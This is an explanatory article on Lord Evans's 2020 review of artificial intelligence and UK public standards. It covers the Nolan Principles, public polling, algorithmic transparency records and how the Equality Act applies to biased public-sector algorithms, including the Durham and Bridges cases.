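# Lord Evans of Weardale's review of artificial intelligence and standards in public life

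## Lord Evans, the committee and the review

*Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* is a report on how public bodies in the United Kingdom can use artificial intelligence (AI) and still meet the ethical standards that the public expects of people in office. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which then advised the Prime Minister on those standards, published it on 10 February 2020. Eight of its 15 recommendations are for government, national bodies and regulators, and seven are for the public and private organisations that deliver public services. Jonathan Evans, Lord Evans of Weardale, a former head of the security service MI5, chaired the committee, but the findings are those of all eight members. Evans signed the foreword and explained the report in public over the next three years, and his emphasis sometimes differed from the report's.

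### Evans and the committee

Evans read classics at Bristol and joined MI5 in 1980. According to the University of Bristol's alumni profile, *Lord Evans of Weardale, former Director General of MI5, on balancing security and ethics*, he took charge of the service's international counter-terrorism work ten days before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and became Director General in 2007. He retired in April 2013. The government's biography, *Lord Jonathan Evans KCB DL*, also mentions work on counter-espionage and cyber threats. He entered the House of Lords in 2014 as a crossbencher, a member who belongs to no party. His five-year term as chair of the committee ran from October 2018 to 31 October 2023.

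John Major, then Prime Minister, set up the committee in October 1994. It could inquire into a whole area of public life and later check whether anyone had acted on its advice, but it could not investigate individual cases. In 2013 the government confirmed that its remit covered everyone who delivers public services, including people not elected or appointed to office. That mattered for the AI review because public bodies often buy their AI systems from private companies.

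The Ethics and Integrity Commission replaced the committee on 13 October 2025, as the committee announced in its last blog notice, *Moving to the Ethics and Integrity Commission* (2025). Like the committee, the commission is an advisory body. It is not a regulator and cannot take up individual cases, according to the government's page about it, *Ethics and Integrity Commission*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, noted that Doug Chalmers, the committee's final chair, became the commission's first chair.

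The committee's most lasting product came in its first report, in 1995, under its first chair, Lord Nolan. This set out the Seven Principles of Public Life, or Nolan Principles:

- Selflessness: acting solely in the public interest.
- Integrity: avoiding obligations to people who might try to sway one's work, taking no private gain from decisions, and declaring interests.
- Objectivity: deciding impartially, fairly and on merit, using the best evidence and without discrimination.
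- Accountability: answering to the public for decisions and submitting to scrutiny.
- Openness: deciding transparently, and withholding information only for clear and lawful reasons.
- Honesty: being truthful.
- Leadership: showing these principles in one's own behaviour and challenging others who fall short.

They apply to ministers, civil servants, councillors, police officers and NHS staff, and also to contractors who provide public services.

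### How the committee worked

The idea for an AI review seems to have come from Evans. He told the journalist Tevye Markson in late 2023 that he had thought the technology might affect public standards, and that some committee members were "slightly surprised" by the direction. The committee announced the review on 25 March 2019 in a press release, *AI and Public Standards*. Under the terms of reference, the committee was to judge whether existing rules would maintain standards as officials relied more on technology to make decisions, and to work out how to build standards into the development, purchase and use of such systems. It was also to consider whether AI changed the meaning of the Nolan Principles, and to make recommendations.

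The committee accepted that people use "AI" for anything from routine data analysis to complex neural networks. Its main concern was machine learning, software that finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict, classify or recommend. One of its first examples was a machine learning system that in 2017 searched public data for signs that a school was likely to be failing. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, began using the technique to choose where to inspect. Teachers protested that the tool was unfair and opaque and could deepen existing biases.

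Members and staff held 50 meetings and calls with individual stakeholders, including police officers, an eye surgeon's hospital, the campaign group Big Brother Watch, Singapore's technology regulator and the Chief Rabbi. Three roundtables followed between 23 May and 5 June 2019, one with practitioners and officials and two with academics and policy experts. In describing its method, the committee counted 19 written submissions in one place and 20 contributors in another; its list has 20 names. The polling company Deltapoll ran two focus groups, one with members of the public and one with front-line public sector officials. The committee did not hold a formal public consultation.

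The contributors are a respectable base for a review of governance, but they lean towards people who study, build, buy or oversee AI systems. They include no organisation of welfare claimants or prisoners, although both groups are likely to be affected early.

The committee also left out general privacy concerns because it judged that they fall outside the Nolan Principles. As a result, the review discusses facial recognition mainly in terms of openness, such as whether the public knows that the police are using it, and says much less about whether anyone should be using it to watch people at all.

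Most of the public sector AI that the committee saw was still in development or at the proof-of-concept stage, with health and policing furthest ahead. The review was therefore largely about preparing rules before AI came into wider use.

Its central conclusion was that the Nolan Principles are "strong, relevant, and do not need reformulating for AI". Contributors broadly agreed, partly because organisations had already written the principles into their codes and partly because the principles cover the ethical problems that AI raises. The committee did see three of them under strain:

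- Openness, because outsiders could not find out where government was using AI, a point on which the committee judged that government was failing.
- Accountability, because AI can blur who is responsible for a decision and leave officials unable to explain it.
- Objectivity, because flawed or prejudiced data can lead a system to discriminate.

It is not very surprising that principles this general survived, since "be accountable" would fit almost any technology. The committee partly conceded this when it wrote that principles are not enough on their own and that it will sometimes be unclear how officials should uphold them. Most of the report is about the gap between stating the principles and applying them.

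### What the public told Deltapoll

Deltapoll also surveyed 2,016 adults in Great Britain between 14 and 17 June 2019. It described AI as software that analyses millions of data points, finds patterns and draws conclusions, then asked respondents how comfortable they would be with six uses of it in government and the public sector. Net comfort is the percentage who were comfortable minus the percentage who were not.

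| Use of AI | Comfortable (%) | Uncomfortable (%) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying fraud in immigration checks | 64 | 26 | +38 |
| Scanning CVs for unqualified applicants | 53 | 33 | +20 |
| Reading medical scans to diagnose cancer | 53 | 36 | +17 |
| Predicting whether petty criminals will commit serious gun or knife crime | 40 | 47 | −7 |
| Devising a care plan for a seven-year-old with special educational needs | 34 | 51 | −17 |
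| Evaluating whether to release a prisoner, by predicting reoffending | 22 | 67 | −45 |

People seem to have been more comfortable with AI detecting something that is already there than with AI judging what should happen to a person. High stakes alone do not explain the order of the results, since a missed cancer can kill and more than half of respondents were comfortable with AI reading the scans. The two crime questions fit this interpretation. Both involve predicting future offences, but the one that ties the prediction to a decision about someone's liberty scored 38 points lower. Deltapoll did not design the questions to separate these factors, so this is only a plausible interpretation.

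Only 31% were confident that government and the public sector would use AI ethically, while 53% were not. Deltapoll then asked what would make people more comfortable:

| Safeguard | More comfortable (%) | Of whom, much more (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A human operator always has the final say | 69 | 31 |
| A right of appeal to a human specialist | 66 | 25 |
| A known accuracy of 95% | 54 | 16 |
| An easy-to-understand explanation of the decision | 51 | 14 |
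| Understanding clearly how the AI works | 51 | 19 |
| Approval by a government ethics regulator | 36 | 10 |

Respondents cared more about having a person who could overrule the machine than about an explanation of how it reached its decision. A regulator's approval reassured them least, with 42% saying it would make no difference and 11% saying it would make them less comfortable. This does not show that they opposed regulation in general, because the question specified a government regulator and most of the same people had just said that they doubted government's ethics.

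A poll on imagined scenarios is reasonable evidence of how people rank uses and safeguards before they have experienced them. With about 2,000 respondents, the sampling error is about two points either way, so the large gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The absolute levels are less reliable. Nobody told respondents how well human officials do the same jobs, and a person who dislikes the idea of an algorithm at a parole hearing might dislike the present system too. Most people who approved of AI in immigration checks will never have to go through one. The prisoner question also leaves open whether people feared the release of someone dangerous or the detention of someone harmless.

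### How Evans presented the review

Evans was optimistic at first. In a blog post of March 2019, *Why CSPL are reviewing artificial intelligence in the public sector*, he predicted that AI would surpass human expertise in law, medicine and policing within a few years. Software would forecast the outcome of arbitration, scanners would spot melanomas better than dermatologists, and analysis of past crime would decide where police patrolled. He wrote that all of this technology was "already here". He named bias and "black boxes" (systems whose workings people cannot follow) as common worries, but presented the police example only as a benefit. In a press release the same week, he was more guarded and spoke of "major ethical and practical challenges".

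Lord Evans's tone had changed by the time the review was published on 10 February 2020. In his press statement, which Local Government Lawyer printed, he still said that AI would transform public services, but he mainly complained that public bodies were not transparent enough about AI and that guidance on transparency and data bias was urgently needed. He now wrote that biased data could automate discrimination.

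The three texts he published that day differ in ways that reflect their readers. In the press statement he called for "enforceable regulation". In the blog post, *High standards can help unleash the potential of AI* (2020), he wrote, "We do not call for a change in the law." The two statements are just about consistent if he meant that existing data protection and equality law was sound and officials lacked only clear instructions on applying it. But the line in the blog post was softer than the report, because the committee also wanted compulsory, published impact assessments and wanted the government's advisory body on data ethics to be put on a statutory basis, a step that would itself require legislation.

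Lord Evans softened his message differently for civil servants. In *Lord Evans: AI can be game-changing for public services* (2020), an article for the trade publication Civil Service World, he treated AI as a matter of general risk management, "something the civil service is well versed in". He wrote that the committee's proposals should surprise nobody in the field and that a new AI "super regulator" would not solve the problems.

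Evans wrote that the public needed reassurance, and gave most attention to disclosure and explanation. In all three, he left out the right of appeal, which the committee recommended and which had reassured 66% of Deltapoll's respondents, compared with 51% for an explanation. He also left out the compulsory impact assessments, perhaps the most demanding thing the committee asked of government.

Accounts of the report's reception differ. The committee's *Minutes of February 2020 Meeting* (2020) record that it had been "well received" and "continued to resonate". In his farewell speech in October 2023, Evans said the report may have been ahead of its time because "nobody took much interest in it when we published it", though it was now "having a second life". His later, less flattering account is probably closer to the truth about the report's wider impact, because the minutes date from seventeen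 days after publication and come from the committee's own staff.

ChatGPT did much to renew attention to the review. In May 2023 Evans opened another post, *AI brings potentially huge benefits to the public sector* (2023), with the chatbot and teachers' complaints that nobody was advising schools about it. Most of the post restates the 2020 report, but two changes stand out. The committee had advised against a dedicated AI regulator, and Evans now introduced that advice with the words "At that time". A year earlier, in the Lords debate *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022), he had still firmly preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. He also dropped, without giving a reason, the claim that explainable AI was a realistic goal for the public sector, which had been prominent in all his 2020 texts. In a submission to a Lords inquiry in August 2023, the Committee on Standards in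 Public Life (2023) admitted that the evidence for its report pre-dated the wide use of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and "may no longer be comprehensive", but maintained that the report's principles still held.

After he left the chair, Evans spoke publicly mostly about other subjects. In July 2025 he warned parliamentarians about Russian and Chinese espionage, cyber-attacks and manipulation of information, according to CPA UK, a parliamentary association. In November 2025 he gave evidence on ethics in government to the House of Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee.

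### From report to follow-up

- 10 February 2020: the committee publishes its report.
- 19 May 2021: ministers present to Parliament the UK government's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021).
- July 2023: Evans (2023) writes to Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI. He thanks the government for its 2021 reply, which he describes as giving its views on "some of our recommendations", and asks what progress it has made on recommendations 1 to 8, those for government, national bodies and regulators. He also writes to the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and the committee sends questions to public bodies and to 49 regulators, of which 25 reply.
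- 2024: under Evans's successor, the committee publishes a progress report, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards: An Update on Progress*. It summarises what departments, regulators and public bodies said they had done, mostly in replies from August to December 2023, and the committee expressly declined to assess whether the policy was working.

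## Telling the public where AI is used and how it decides

When the Committee on Standards in Public Life took evidence in 2019, there was no list of the AI systems public bodies were using, and the government published no central audit. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government's own advisory body on data and AI, told the committee it was "not aware of any body with systematic knowledge" of where automated decision-making tools were in use. Staff at the CDEI and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, could not find out which departments had such systems, even though they were helping to write AI policy. Most of what outsiders knew came from journalists and academics, who pieced it together from freedom of information requests, parliamentary questions and badly formatted procurement data.

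This is strong evidence that government was failing on openness, because the people complaining were among those best placed to know. The committee had the same difficulty and had to cite the Guardian for the claim that a third of councils used algorithms in welfare decisions. Its judgement that the public sector had so far adopted little AI is also less secure than it looks, because it could not count undisclosed systems.

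Contributors had particular trouble getting information about policing and criminal justice. They said public bodies in general disclosed little because hostile press coverage had made them wary and private suppliers could claim commercial confidentiality. The public also cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to request information from private companies that provide public services. No regulator enforced disclosure of AI systems, so it often depended on the conscience of whoever ran the project. As examples of good practice, the committee named the ethics committee that advises on data science at West Midlands Police, which publishes its minutes in full, including its criticisms of the police, and Moorfields Eye Hospital, which had a section of its website on its machine learning work with the company DeepMind.

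The committee wanted the public to know what an AI system is for, how officials use it and how it affects people's lives. It did not want public bodies to publish everything. People in its focus groups thought too much information was as unhelpful as too little, and the committee saw no general need to release source code.

### The black-box argument

Telling a claimant that the council uses an algorithm does not explain why the council turned down the claim. Explainability is the extent to which people can understand how a system reached a result. The committee thought that fears of black boxes, systems that lack explainability, "may be overstated".

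The review's technical argument starts from the data that public bodies hold, much of which is in simple, readable formats such as demographic records. On such data, a simple model whose variables and weights a person can inspect often predicts about as well as a complicated one. Reuben Binns, a researcher at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, told the committee that with the simpler model "you are not going to sacrifice that much on accuracy". If he was right, an official who chooses a black box for this kind of work usually loses the explanation and gains little accuracy.

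The committee also heard that the obstacles were often commercial. Companies said they could often make their products more explainable, but public sector buyers rarely asked them to. Some contributors thought trade secrecy was a bigger barrier than the mathematics. This evidence calls for a little caution, because suppliers have an interest in telling a standards committee that they could explain their products if customers wanted it. The CDEI agreed that developers could build in some explainability if the buyer made it a priority from the start, but it also drew on conversations with industry.

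Human decisions are not transparent either. The committee pointed out that it can be hard to establish how an official reached a decision about a benefits claimant, and that software used alongside the official may at least show which variables mattered.

The committee thought the explanation required should depend on the decision. Where a decision affects someone's rights or access to a service, that person should normally get the reasons in their own case. For a minor administrative task, a general description of the system may be enough. A regulator may also need to keep secret how its software detects rule-breaking, in case companies learn to evade it. In such cases the committee put the burden of proof on the official who wants to withhold the explanation.

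Some legal experts told the committee that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains no right to an explanation of an automated decision, because the idea appears only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. The ICO and the Turing Institute argued in draft guidance that the right is implicit in the binding articles on access to information and automated decisions. The committee agreed with the ICO and considered its guidance sufficient. That was fairly trusting, because although courts must consider ICO guidance, a claimant relying on it has a weaker case than one who can cite the words of a statute.

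The larger weakness is the committee's reason for largely setting aside the problem of neural networks, which pass data through layers of numerical weights learned from examples. It accepted that they can be very hard to follow, but had heard that the public sector was unlikely to use them in the near future. This was doubtful even in 2020. The same report discussed police facial recognition, software for identifying eye disease and Hampshire County Council's trial of Amazon Echo speakers in the homes of people receiving social care. By then, developers normally used neural networks for all three kinds of task.

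Within a few years the premise was plainly wrong. The Ministry of Defence told the Committee on Standards in Public Life, for its progress report, that by 2023 it had authorised some teams to use large language models such as ChatGPT, which are very large neural networks, for specific tasks. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an entry in the OECD's online catalogue of AI policies, describes an application that uses a language model to draft fraud risk assessments for the Public Sector Fraud Authority. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, November 2026) reported that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. Thomas learned this from a freedom of information request, the method outsiders had depended on in 2019.

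Part of the committee's argument still holds, because a department that wants to rank benefit claims from structured records can choose a simple model, and probably should. But there is no comparably simple model for summarising thousands of letters or answering questions in plain English. A language model can generate a reason for its answer, but that reason may not describe how the model reached the answer. A department that buys access to a company's model usually cannot redesign it. The campaign group Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* complains of a lack of transparency about how such models store and process data, whether government builds or buys them.

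The committee's rule for this situation is that officials who use a very complex system must justify why their need for it outweighs the need for transparency. In 2020 the rule was for rare exceptions, but it now applies to a good deal of ordinary office software, which may be why Evans no longer called explainable AI a realistic goal by 2023.

### Legal statements and impact assessments

In recommendation 2, the committee asked every public sector organisation to publish a statement of how its use of AI complies with the law before deploying a system. It adapted the idea from a proposal for criminal justice by the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors. Legal experts had told the committee that public bodies often pieced together a legal basis for new technology from older laws. Campaigners and citizens could challenge that basis in court. One claimant challenged South Wales Police's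 use of facial recognition and lost in the High Court in September 2019. The committee thought that many such cases might clarify the law but would also damage trust in the technology.

A statement that a system is legal does not show whether it is a good idea, so the committee turned to impact assessments, which are structured reviews of the harm a system could do. Public bodies already did assessments for data protection and often for equality, but contributors thought that neither kind covered all the risks to public standards. They pointed the committee to two models.

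| | Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Turing Institute's Stakeholder Impact Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Mandatory for the government's automated decision systems | Part of UK government guidance |
| Form | Electronic questionnaire | Open-ended questions |
| Example | Will there be a documented process for testing datasets for bias? | Is the outcome that the system optimises for defined in a fair and widely acceptable way? |
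| Result | A risk score | An analysis of who could be affected and how to reduce harm |
| Choice of questions | Set centrally | Public bodies can add their own |

The Canadian questionnaire makes systems easy to compare and prevents departments from quietly leaving out awkward subjects. But a team can truthfully tick the box for having a bias-testing process without having asked whether the system has the right goal. The Turing questions address that problem, though they allow a department keen on its project to write questions it knows it will pass, or, as one expert told the committee, "mark their own homework".

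The committee wanted the assessment, like Canada's, to be compulsory and set by an organisation with no stake in the project. It said officials should repeat the assessment as the system develops, as under the Turing model, and should have to publish it. It also said the government should look at merging it with the data protection assessment to limit the paperwork.

The formal recommendation is weaker than this argument. In the summary of its report, the committee wrote that assessments should be "mandatory, published, and set by the CDEI". In recommendation 7, it asked government only to "consider" how to integrate a requirement for them into existing processes, then added that they should be mandatory and published. The recommendation does not mention the CDEI. In the discussion leading up to it, the committee quoted the CDEI on the need to give officials an incentive to carry out assessments,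 but did not propose that the CDEI should set them. A minister could therefore claim to have followed the first part of the recommendation by considering the matter, without introducing a requirement.

### The dispute over a register

Recommendation 8, that government should set guidelines on how public bodies disclose their AI systems, was a compromise. The Law Society had called for a national register of the algorithms used in criminal justice. The CDEI thought such a register, with suitable thresholds and exceptions, would support the Nolan Principles and make it easier to assess the impact of public sector systems. It suggested other parts of the public sector might have one too and expressed an interest in overseeing it.

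The committee agreed that a register could extend beyond criminal justice "if a sensible threshold is set", but decided against creating a register. It expected AI to spread so widely that it feared the bureaucratic task would be overwhelming. Contributors had found similar registers of procurement data incomplete and hard to search. The committee also thought that ordinary people would look on the website of the public body concerned rather than think of going to central government.

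The worry about poor data was reasonable. The point about websites was weaker, because a public body can publish the same information on its own website and in a central collection. A patient may start with the hospital's website, but a journalist or MP who wants to know which hospitals use a system needs the information in one place. The committee's finding on openness was largely about people in that position, including government advisers.

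The committee's alternative, guidelines on what officials should disclose about AI, also had a known flaw. The Freedom of Information Act already required public bodies to publish certain information without waiting for a request, and the ICO had told the committee that it was difficult to assess how far they complied. Without a central list, it would be hard to notice which bodies had disclosed nothing about their use of AI.

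### What the government built

In its May 2021 reply, the UK government made much the same promise on recommendations 2 and 8. It would work with the CDEI to pilot a way of making public sector algorithms more transparent, as it had already said it would in its National Data Strategy of September 2020. It did not commit to statements of legal compliance. On impact assessments, it pointed to the questions and simple scoring system in its Data Ethics Framework and to a forthcoming AI strategy, but did not address whether assessments should be compulsory or public. The same reply cites an international statement, signed by the UK, that favours impact assessments "made transparent wherever possible". Ministers had endorsed something close to recommendation 7 in principle, but they declined to make it a rule.

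The promised pilot produced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which the government published in November 2021. The ATRS is a form on which a public body records how and why it uses an algorithmic tool. The government publishes the completed records in a single repository on its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, although the committee had advised against a central collection.

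The form was voluntary at first. Ministers announced on 6 February 2024 that all government departments would have to use it, but the rules on who had to publish what came only in December, in the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). This delay probably explains why some later accounts date the requirement to 2025.

The requirement covers central government departments, and associated public bodies that serve or regularly deal with the public. From the pilot stage onwards, they must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. This includes benefits scoring systems, chatbots on government websites and language models that summarise consultation responses. It does not normally include models that inform general policy, or civil servants'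 use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings.

The exemptions follow freedom of information law. Officials are to imagine that someone has requested the full record, then remove only what they could lawfully withhold, for instance because it would endanger national security or help people manipulate the system. They may leave out a whole record only where they could not even confirm that the tool exists. The policy also warns against using commercial confidentiality too broadly, which partly addresses the committee's complaint about suppliers.

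*Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on an OECD website, reports that 125 records had been published by April 2026. It also reports that by the end of 2025 the government had met its target of publishing a record for every qualifying tool that departments had identified as of March that year. The article is a friendly source, as it ends by offering governments help from a network that took part in a review of the standard. The target covered only tools that departments had identified themselves, and it excluded their associated public bodies. The 125 records therefore show that departments are using the form, but not how many tools they have missed.

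The register has not overwhelmed anyone so far, partly because it leaves out so much. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* makes publishing records optional for the rest of the public sector, including councils and police forces, although the committee had found secrecy most worrying in policing. The staff use of AI that Thomas described at the Ministry of Defence would probably not need a record either, because drafting an internal document does not decide anyone's case or involve contact with the public.

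The ATRS meets recommendation 8 for central government and goes further than the committee asked, because disclosure there is now compulsory. How far it meets recommendations 2 and 7 depends on how generously it is judged. In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Input to the Committee on Standards in Public Life* (2024) described the standard as "directly addressing" recommendation 8 but only "linking to" the other two, because records include information about relevant impact assessments. The committee's progress report strengthened this to "in line with" both recommendations and added that records also include information on legal requirements.

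The department's more modest wording is more accurate. Recommendation 2 called for a statement of compliance before a system goes into service, but the UK government requires records for tools that departments are "currently using". A record that mentions the relevant law partly meets the recommendation, but it may appear after the tool has begun to affect people.

Recommendation 7 remains unmet. Departments must publish a record, which can list the assessments they have made, but they do not have to carry out a new assessment or publish one in full. Some departments have voluntarily moved closer to what the committee recommended. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, told the committee in 2023 that it had added fairness, human review and explainability to its data protection assessment, much as the committee had suggested. The ATRS also does not give people the reasons for decisions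 in their own cases, because each record describes a tool and contains nothing about the people whose cases it handles.

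## Data bias, discrimination and the Equality Act

An AI system may treat some groups worse than others even if the department using it publishes a record of the system and explains every decision clearly. The usual cause is data bias, meaning flaws or past prejudice in the data the system learned from. Most people in the Committee on Standards in Public Life's focus groups thought data bias was more serious than unexplained decisions or a lack of human responsibility.

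### How bias gets in

Some data bias comes from past decisions. The committee gave the example of a company that trains software on the CVs of people it has already hired. If the managers who hired them preferred men, the software will learn to favour men too, as happened with a recruitment system that Amazon developed in 2014. Bias can also occur without anyone being prejudiced. If developers train a skin cancer tool only on pictures of white skin, it will be less accurate for everyone else.

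Data scientists told the committee that leaving race, sex and age out of a model was good practice, but they expected it to achieve little because other data can act as proxies for these protected characteristics. A postcode, for example, can be a proxy for ethnicity. Marion Oswald, a legal academic who had looked at a draft West Midlands Police tool, suspected that its count of how often officers had stopped and searched a person might also be a proxy. Other proxies are harder to spot. For example, software that analyses police interviews might treat defensive answers as a sign that someone will reoffend, when the answers were defensive because officers questioned men and ethnic minorities more aggressively.

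Leaving out a characteristic can also make a model less fair. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women have otherwise identical records, and that 20% of the men and 10% of the women reoffend. A model without data on sex would predict a 15% risk for everyone, because 300 of the 2,000 people reoffend. This overstates the women's risk by half. If the police offered a rehabilitation programme only to people with a predicted risk below 12%, no woman would get a place, although their actual risk is 10%. The CDEI made the same argument about sex and reoffending, but without a numerical example.

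The example assumes that the reoffending figures are accurate, which is often a mistake. Police data cover only the crimes the police find. If officers search one ethnic group more often, that group may appear to reoffend more even if it behaves no differently, and a model that includes ethnicity will treat a difference in policing as a difference in risk. So whether deleting a characteristic helps depends partly on whether the difference in the data reflects a real difference in reoffending. Even if it does, a man who will never offend again might reasonably object to getting a worse score because of what other men do.

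The committee saw no reason to treat discrimination by an algorithm more leniently than discrimination by an official. Both breach the Nolan Principle of objectivity, and an unfair rejection by a public body harms a person just as much when software is involved.

### Are people any fairer?

Policy experts gave the committee three reasons not to be too pessimistic. One was that machine learning can expose existing discrimination. This is a good reason to analyse past decisions, but a department can do that without letting software influence new ones.

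They also said that the officials whom AI replaces have prejudices of their own. That is true, but the software could still be worse, and somebody has to measure the bias in both. A biased system can also affect more cases than a single prejudiced official, because it can repeat the same error in every office that uses it.

Some contributors went further and thought AI might become fairer than people, in which case the duty of objectivity could one day oblige public bodies to use it. They cited the "hungry judge" study, in which Shai Danziger and colleagues found that Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a break. The committee did not mention that other researchers had disputed this. In 2011 Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that the boards usually heard prisoners without lawyers last, and that these prisoners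 succeeded less often. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they had allowed for this. The study examined only human judges, so it gives no evidence that software would do better.

### Does a diverse workforce help?

Experts pressed the committee hardest for diversity in the teams that build and run AI, arguing that people from a single background are less likely to notice discrimination. In recommendation 10, the committee told providers of public services to take into account "a diverse range of behaviours, backgrounds and points of view". The recommendation does not mention recruitment, but in the text before it the committee called for diversity in the workforce, in training and in datasets.

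The case for diverse datasets is strong, as the skin cancer example shows, while the case for diverse teams is plausible but less well supported. For *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), Bo Cowgill and colleagues had about 400 AI engineers write programs to predict people's mathematical ability. Biased training data caused most of the bias in the results. The researchers found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased programs, but engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved accuracy. This is one experiment on one task, and it did not test whether a mixed team would ask better questions about a project before building anything. Still, it suggests that a public body with a limited budget should probably spend it on better data first.

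The UK government's 2021 reply covered only recommendations 1 to 8, so ministers never answered this one. They came closest by mentioning procurement guidelines that favour diverse buying teams. In 2023 the committee asked public bodies how they tackled bias. Its summary of their answers mentioned checks on datasets, equality analyses and expert panels, but not who worked on the systems.

### The Durham tool and two kinds of discrimination

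The main law against biased decisions is the Equality Act 2010, which protects nine characteristics, including age, race and sex. To show how the Act might apply to AI, the committee quoted the barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters on the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary began using in 2017. The tool sorted people in custody by their risk of committing further crimes, based partly on their age, gender and postcode. A custody officer used the result to help decide whether to offer someone a programme that would keep them out of court.

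Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage and there is no good enough justification. The three inputs raise different claims:

| Input | Most likely claim | Can the police justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Direct age discrimination | Yes, if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim |
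| Gender | Direct sex discrimination | No |
| Postcode | Indirect race discrimination | Yes, on the same test as for age |

Allen and Masters thought that the police could offer a justification only for indirect race discrimination. This is wrong because section 13(2) of the Act expressly allows a public body to justify direct age discrimination. The committee printed the error without comment. The error matters in practice because age often helps to predict reoffending, and a police force could at least argue that using it is proportionate.

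Allen and Masters also suggested that the postcode could support a claim of direct race discrimination. Such a claim looks difficult to prove, because courts have generally required a proxy to match the protected characteristic exactly, and few postcodes contain only one ethnic group.

The rule on sex conflicts with the CDEI's argument about reoffending. If the police include sex in a model to avoid overstating women's risk of reoffending, a man who gets a worse score can claim direct discrimination, which the police generally cannot defend as justified. If they leave it out, women could at most claim indirect discrimination, which the police may be able to justify. The law therefore gives public bodies a reason to use the model that is less accurate for women. The committee printed both arguments, in different chapters, but did not discuss the conflict.

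### The equality duty and the Bridges ruling

A person can bring a discrimination claim only if they suspect something is wrong, and someone turned down in Durham might never learn that their postcode had counted against them. Partly for this reason, the Public Sector Equality Duty, which applies without anyone having to prove that a service has harmed them, is more promising. Under section 149 of the Act, public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. Contributors called the duty the best single tool against data bias because officials have to think about equality while they are still designing a service.

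The Court of Appeal soon showed how much the duty could require. The committee's report cited the High Court's 2019 judgment that South Wales Police's use of facial recognition was lawful. On 11 August 2020, six months after the report, the appeal judges overturned that judgment on three of five grounds. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had twice been near the cameras. According to the Court of Appeal's press summary, the police had scanned perhaps 500,000 faces and compared them with watchlists of 400 to 800 people.

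In its full judgment, *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the court did not find that the software was biased. It found that the police had breached the equality duty because they had never taken reasonable steps to find out. The judges rejected several excuses that other public bodies might also have used:

- An officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges replied that people misidentify faces too, and that the check did not tell the police whether the software was biased.
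- The supplier would not release details of its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges thought this understandable, but said that the police could not delegate their duty.
- The project was only a trial. The judges said that it was, if anything, more important to gather information at that stage.

The police also offered statistics from a constable who had reviewed 290 alerts. Of these, 208 were false, and about 98% of both the true and false alerts were for white people. He saw no sign of bias. But the police had deleted the images of everyone who did not trigger an alert, so they did not know who else the cameras had scanned. If there were 200 false alerts among 400,000 white people and two among 1,000 black people, almost all the false alerts would be for white people, yet the error rate for black people would be four times as high.

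The police deleted the images to protect privacy, which made bias harder to measure. The committee did not consider this trade-off because it had left general privacy concerns out of its review.

Oliver Buckley of the CDEI had told the committee that it might be "unacceptable not to know the ways in which your system is biased". Since Bridges, that has been close to the law for public bodies, although they need only take reasonable steps to find out. The equality duty governs only how officials reach a decision, so a police force that tests its software properly and finds some bias could still meet the duty and keep using the software, though it would then risk an ordinary discrimination claim. The court in Bridges also held that the police's use of facial recognition was a proportionate interference with privacy, and it granted only a declaration that they had broken the law.

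### The guidance arrives

In recommendation 3, the committee asked the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces the Act, to work with the Alan Turing Institute and the CDEI to write guidance for public bodies. Officials needed to know how the Act applied to automated decisions and how to measure and reduce bias. The three organisations met in February 2020 and then put the work on hold. In its May 2021 reply, the UK government said the EHRC would produce the guidance in the next financial year.

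The EHRC published the guidance on 1 September 2022, more than two and a half years after the committee's report. In a press release, *Equality watchdog takes action to address discrimination in use of artificial intelligence* (2022), it also promised to look at how roughly 30 local authorities were using AI, amid concerns that automated systems were wrongly flagging some families as fraud risks.

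The guidance, *Artificial intelligence in public services* (2022), includes a checklist and covers systems that public bodies buy as well as those they build. In one example, a police force arrests young people and black people more than others, then trains facial recognition software on their pictures. The software influences whom the police arrest next and may reinforce the original bias. The force suspends the system and considers retraining it on data "free from bias". The example describes the problem clearly, but its solution is too simple. The committee had asked for guidance partly because experts doubted that anyone could remove bias completely.

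In February 2026 the EHRC's web page still listed its last update as 1 September 2022, about three months before ChatGPT came out. The EHRC has since added other material, including case studies of councils and *New guidance on AI and equality available to public sector bodies*, which covers decisions to buy or use AI. Recommendation 3 was therefore met late.

### Visas and benefits

The committee had also said that a Home Office tool for sorting visa applications could clearly repeat past bias. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged the tool in court. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), the council argued that the tool directly discriminated by taking account of nationality, which counts as race under the Act. The council also described a feedback loop in which officials refused more applicants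 from "suspect" countries, and the refusals then justified keeping those countries on the list.

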